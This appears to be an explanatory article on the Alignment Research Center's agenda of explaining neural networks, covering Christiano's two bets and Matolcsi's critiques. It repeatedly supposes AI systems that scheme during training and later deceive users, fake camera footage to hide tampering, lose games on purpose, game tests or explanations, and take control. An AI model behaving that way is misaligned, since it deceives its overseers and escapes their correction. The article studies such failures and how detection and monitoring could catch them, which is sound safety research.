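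To get round this, ARC's researchers often assumed that they had a reliable catastrophe detector that was too slow to use on every action. They could treat the model and the detector as one large network, try to explain why it so rarely reports a catastrophe, and concentrate on the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for tracing the output back to those parts. The detector might be a weaker, trusted model that reasons for a very long time. Matolcsi also wondered whether such a model would stay trustworthy during long debates with copies of itself.

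Timing makes the problem harder. A large model spends much of its training learning to predict text, before anyone has given it a task such as guarding a diamond. ARC would have to start its search then, when low loss on text is the only thing to explain, and find an explanation general enough to adapt to any later task. Matolcsi finds this daunting. He also asks what ARC would do if a developer had trained its base model years earlier and was now only refining it. He thinks the plan might fail in that case, because ARC couldn't have watched the original training.

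A defender of ARC's approach replied that the same argument would seem to show that training can't work. A network doesn't have enough weights to memorise "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately. It has to compress some facts into a general rule and memorise others, such as Obama's first name. Gradient descent makes these trade-offs as it lowers the loss, without anyone specifying them. If ARC could find a score for explanations that paralleled the training loss, the search would treat as basic only what is basic in the model. A model that deceives people has reasons for doing so, so "the model acts deceptively" wouldn't be basic, and the search would have to explain it.

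Matolcsi wasn't persuaded. He accepted that a preference for simple solutions, updated on data, can produce a good model of the world. But nothing in that process removes scheming, and what ARC's search must do is harder. It would have to explain scheming reliably, even though doing so hardly improves the account of the model's performance, while ignoring all the other details that don't affect performance either. He saw no reason to expect any score to favor explanations that do both.

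Christiano's 2026 reply is that ARC no longer needs to choose what to explain. The current plan uses a family of estimators,

G_m(X | π),

where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation. If X is random, π can be empty. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC wants a single π of roughly a trillion numbers that lets the estimator answer typical questions about the network. The network also has endless unstructured details that don't belong in π, and the estimator deals with those by computing for longer. A very specific question may need some extra advice, about as long as the question itself. Asking how a model responds to one particular 256-bit password, for instance, might take 256 more bits.

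This answers part of the objection. A dangerous mechanism the model has learned is stored somewhere in the weights, so an explanation as large as the weights should be able to include it. The search for gravity is also unnecessary, because π only has to cover the structure that training put in the weights.

Even if an explanation has room for a mechanism, the search may not find it. Suppose the search tests each candidate π on random questions, and a dangerous mechanism affects the answer to one question in a million. A π that leaves out the mechanism does just as well on the other 999,999. The matching sampling principle has a similar gap, since an estimator can satisfy it by returning zero for very rare events. Following the training run might help, because the algorithm could record the mechanism as it forms, but ARC doesn't have that algorithm yet. Christiano acknowledges that the new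 plan is much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

### Unusual reasons and false alarms

Matolcsi also criticised mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal for raising an alarm when a model produces a normal-looking result for an abnormal reason. It is hard to say what counts as a different reason, so ARC often studied a simpler case called *safe distillation*. A slow model T is trustworthy, and a fast model U has learned to give the same answers. U might be a schemer that will start giving different answers once it is in use. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from T's without running T.

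This could be possible in principle, because U must contain whatever it used to predict T's answers. Matolcsi's counterexample is a chess network U and a program T that searches every possible continuation of the game, which takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations with parts of T's search. He thinks it is just as hopeless to match a model that answers immediately with one that reasons at length in words.

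Without a trusted model for comparison, the method has to rely on examples of good behaviour. Suppose the examples show an AI protecting a diamond from ordinary thieves. Later a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but for a different reason than in the examples. ARC had accepted from the start that new defences could set off false alarms. Matolcsi expected false alarms all the time, perhaps whenever a thief brought an unfamiliar drill, while others at ARC expected them only in outlandish cases. They couldn't settle the disagreement because they had no algorithm to test.

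ARC's proposed remedy relies on the fact that incomplete sensor tampering tends to produce inconsistent readings. It would involve predicting what the cameras would show if the AI took only some of its planned actions, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of tampering. If the AI is defending the diamond honestly, leaving out the step where it locks the door might let a thief in, and every camera would show an empty vault. If the AI is faking the footage, leaving out half of its actions might mean that it tampers with one camera but not the other, so the two would disagree.

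Matolcsi thinks this is clever, and he supports experiments that disrupt a model's plans or activations to see what comes out. He has several doubts about it as a general solution:

- A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, although an efficient search might make this manageable.
- An AI could hire people to fake all the footage. Removing "hire them" leaves no tampering at all, so the cameras never disagree.
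- An honest AI might be protecting the cameras from a thief who wants to tamper with them. If it carries out only half of its plan, the thief gets to half of the cameras, and the method blames the AI.

ARC hoped to handle the hired people by removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include the claim that they tamper with the first camera, which one could delete while keeping the second. But an explanation of honest protection presumably also includes facts like gravity being constant, and Matolcsi has no idea what the cameras would show if one deleted those. ARC had no solution for the thief who tampers.

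Explanations that refer to goals cause a related problem. We can expect to find food in a shop without knowing how it got there, because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. An explanation of an AI's success may need similar shortcuts when people or other AI systems are involved. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether or not the diamond is there. Matolcsi didn't know how much an explanation could safely rely on goals in this way.

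In his answer, Christiano agrees that if one AI built another, people would be unsure whether the new system was safe, and says that the first AI would be unsure too. ARC hopes to give good methods to automated researchers, just as it would to human ones, but it doesn't promise that every later system will be safe.

A model that has always been scheming might turn on its users for the same reason it behaved well in training: at the time, that was the best way to gain power. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to cover both actions, the alarm doesn't go off, but a narrower definition brings back the false alarms.

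Experiments so far give some support to the pessimists. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a range of detectors on models deliberately trained to behave oddly. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake. They didn't have the kind of explanation ARC wants, so their results don't show how well ARC's version of anomaly detection would work.

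Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it. ARC's current plan therefore relies mostly on estimating how often a model will fail.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He calls this one much riskier and puts its probability below 50%.

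His example of the gap is GPT-5.6, whose success rate on randomly generated mathematics problems nobody can predict by analysing how it works. He contrasts this with other surprising experiments. Someone might expect simulated billiard balls to spread evenly over a table and find that they favour one side, or expect a search program to solve 1% of a set of puzzles and find that it solves 99%. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their analysis to agree with the result. He thinks neural networks are more complex than these systems but not different in kind.

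Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the methods to models trained on real data, and to use the explanations to make estimates that meet ARC's targets, including answers that sampling can't provide. He values the work as a backup because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman.

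He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which means some time in 2027. He says the plan is now specific enough to prove wrong. Matolcsi puts ARC's chance of success at about 0%. He admits that this may sound overconfident, but says that with so much at stake, he would have had to keep working at ARC if his estimate were any higher.

The second bet is based on the history of mathematics. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Developers now use gradient descent to find more complex behaviour, so perhaps gradient descent can find the explanations too. Christiano says only that this history gives some reason for optimism.

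The twin primes fit his view well. No one has proved that there are infinitely many, but the heuristic argument takes only a few lines. Matolcsi recalls that he and his colleagues at ARC went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic argument that seemed not much more complex than the statement. They were less sure about some well-known formulas, such as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6.

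His most worrying example is the *Hadamard conjecture*. If it is true, then for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of +1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it.

A rough calculation shows how surprising these tables are. Two random rows of length 100 agree in exactly half of their places with a probability of about 0.08, and a table with 100 rows has 4,950 pairs of rows. If we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of suitable tables is

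2^10,000 × 0.08^4,950 ≈ 10^(−2,400).

The pairs aren't quite independent, because the number of places where two rows agree restricts the counts for other pairs to odd or even values. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 10^(−970), which is still effectively zero. Yet mathematicians know how to build a table of this size. James Joseph Sylvester built the first examples in 1867, and mathematicians have found constructions for many particular sizes. Each construction explains its own cases, but ARC's researchers still knew of no simple reason that covers every multiple of 4. By ARC's principle, either there is such a reason and everybody has missed it, or the conjecture is false.

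The historical argument has other weaknesses. Mathematicians tend to choose problems that seem likely to have an answer, so their success rate may not carry over to whatever gradient descent produces. They have also had as long as they needed. People saw apples fall and the Moon move for thousands of years before Newton connected the two, but a developer may need an explanation by the end of a training run.

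ARC has one advantage over the mathematicians. It can follow a training run from the start, whereas nobody followed the Moon's orbit from its beginning.

The evidence from trained networks is limited and not very encouraging. A computer can quickly train the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but ARC's researchers have explained only part of it. They were working by hand, but the bet is about automatic search. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet succeed even with the simplest networks, and that explaining this collection would be a huge milestone. He said ARC would be prepared to give up a method if it scaled worse than training itself.

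Another commenter there claimed to have already calculated that network's accuracy from its weights. The result, 0.953019, matched the figure from sampling to six decimal places. A sampled figure normally differs a little from the true one, so a match this close may mean the calculation used the same samples. The code was private when the commenter described it, so the claim is hard to check.

Someone else objected that the idea sounded like a bet on P = NP. If P equalled NP, finding a solution to a problem would never be much harder than checking one. Christiano agreed that ARC might fail but said that the two questions weren't really related. His bet compares the difficulty of finding an explanation with the difficulty of finding the phenomenon, which training has already done, so it doesn't require every hard search to become easy.

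Chess could provide a test case more complex than tiny networks but simpler than language models. Christiano suggests starting without a network, by estimating White's chance of winning from a position if both players move at random. The estimate should be more accurate than one from simulating random games with the same amount of computation, and he thinks this is probably very tractable. The algorithm might track how features of the position change during the game, then add interactions between features for more precision.

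The next step would be NNUE, the network that evaluates positions for the chess program Stockfish. The task would be to estimate from its weights how closely its evaluations match the results of random games. Christiano says succeeding would be a huge deal for ARC and perhaps 50% of the way to explaining a language model. He expects fully explaining a chess program to be about as hard as fully explaining a language model, except that the chess program's inputs are precisely defined.

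### From an explanation to a safer model

Ordinary training can only penalise behaviour that occurs during training. Suppose models A and B give the same answers to every training question, but B lies once it infers that it is not being trained. Their training losses are identical, so gradient descent does not favour A. Developers can adjust the data, the network's design or the order of training and hope to get A.

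Christiano wants to change the loss. If an estimator could use a model's weights and an explanation of the model to work out the probability p of a lie in situations that never arise in training, developers could minimise something like L + cp, where L is the usual loss and c sets how much the lies matter. A and B would then have different losses. Christiano prefers this mainly because it should work even if powerful models always learn to do whatever training rewards, no matter what else the developers adjust.

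One critic in the comments on *Returning to ARC* thinks this skips an earlier problem. The critic argues that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it works for, what they meant, and what happens as a result, so one can't find it in the model's computation. An employee who follows an instruction to the letter might be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and who else it affected. There are endless ways to group a model's internal states, and on this view the weights don't determine which grouping matters to people. The critic accepts that explanations could help with narrower questions, such as whether a model concealed information or took an irreversible step without asking.

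Christiano doesn't appear to have answered this comment directly, but his replies to others suggest an answer. People choose a question, and the explanation helps an estimator answer it. The explanation isn't supposed to contain labels such as "aligned" or "trying". If a chess model sometimes loses on purpose, the estimator will never report that the model isn't trying. But when someone asks how likely the model is to win one of those games, the estimate will be lower, because the explanation has to include whatever normally makes the model win.

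For a more dangerous model, the question might be how likely people would be to think something looked horribly wrong if they investigated the incident. That probability should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take control. The investigators supply the human judgement, so nobody has to find it in the weights.

This reply works for harms people would recognise on inspection. The critic's main point still holds, because people have to decide what to ask, and some harms are hard to put into a question about a single incident. The commenter who raised the lookup table in 2025 gave the example of young people who treat a chatbot as a mentor and get too much praise for questionable ideas. No single answer would look catastrophic, and the harm depends on the reader.

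A capable model might also take control in a way that no investigation would reveal. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the moment when the evidence would be most damning. He thinks reliable answers to questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants, but he doesn't consider them foolproof.

To go further, ARC would need to refer to causes as well as observations, for example by defining the presence of the diamond as whatever normally makes the cameras, the pressure plate and the other sensors agree. One commenter asked how anyone would know that this definition had picked out the diamond rather than pictures of diamonds or the habits of the people who labelled the data. Christiano has some ideas about why the approach should work but says they are far from complete.

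The same commenter had earlier asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that ARC would have to analyse its algorithm against that kind of model, including one that pursues a low loss only so that it can take over later. The analysis would have to show that the algorithm still detects and penalises the bad behaviour. ARC can't do this yet because it has no algorithm for large trained networks.

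Other commenters asked about models that keep learning after their release. An explanation of such a model would go out of date as its weights changed, so the algorithm that wrote the explanation during training would have to keep running. Commenters also asked about groups of AI systems that interact over long periods, where asking about one model's weights might not reveal a failure that arises from interactions between models. Another worry was that a compact explanation of how a model does something difficult could also help developers build more capable models at lower cost.
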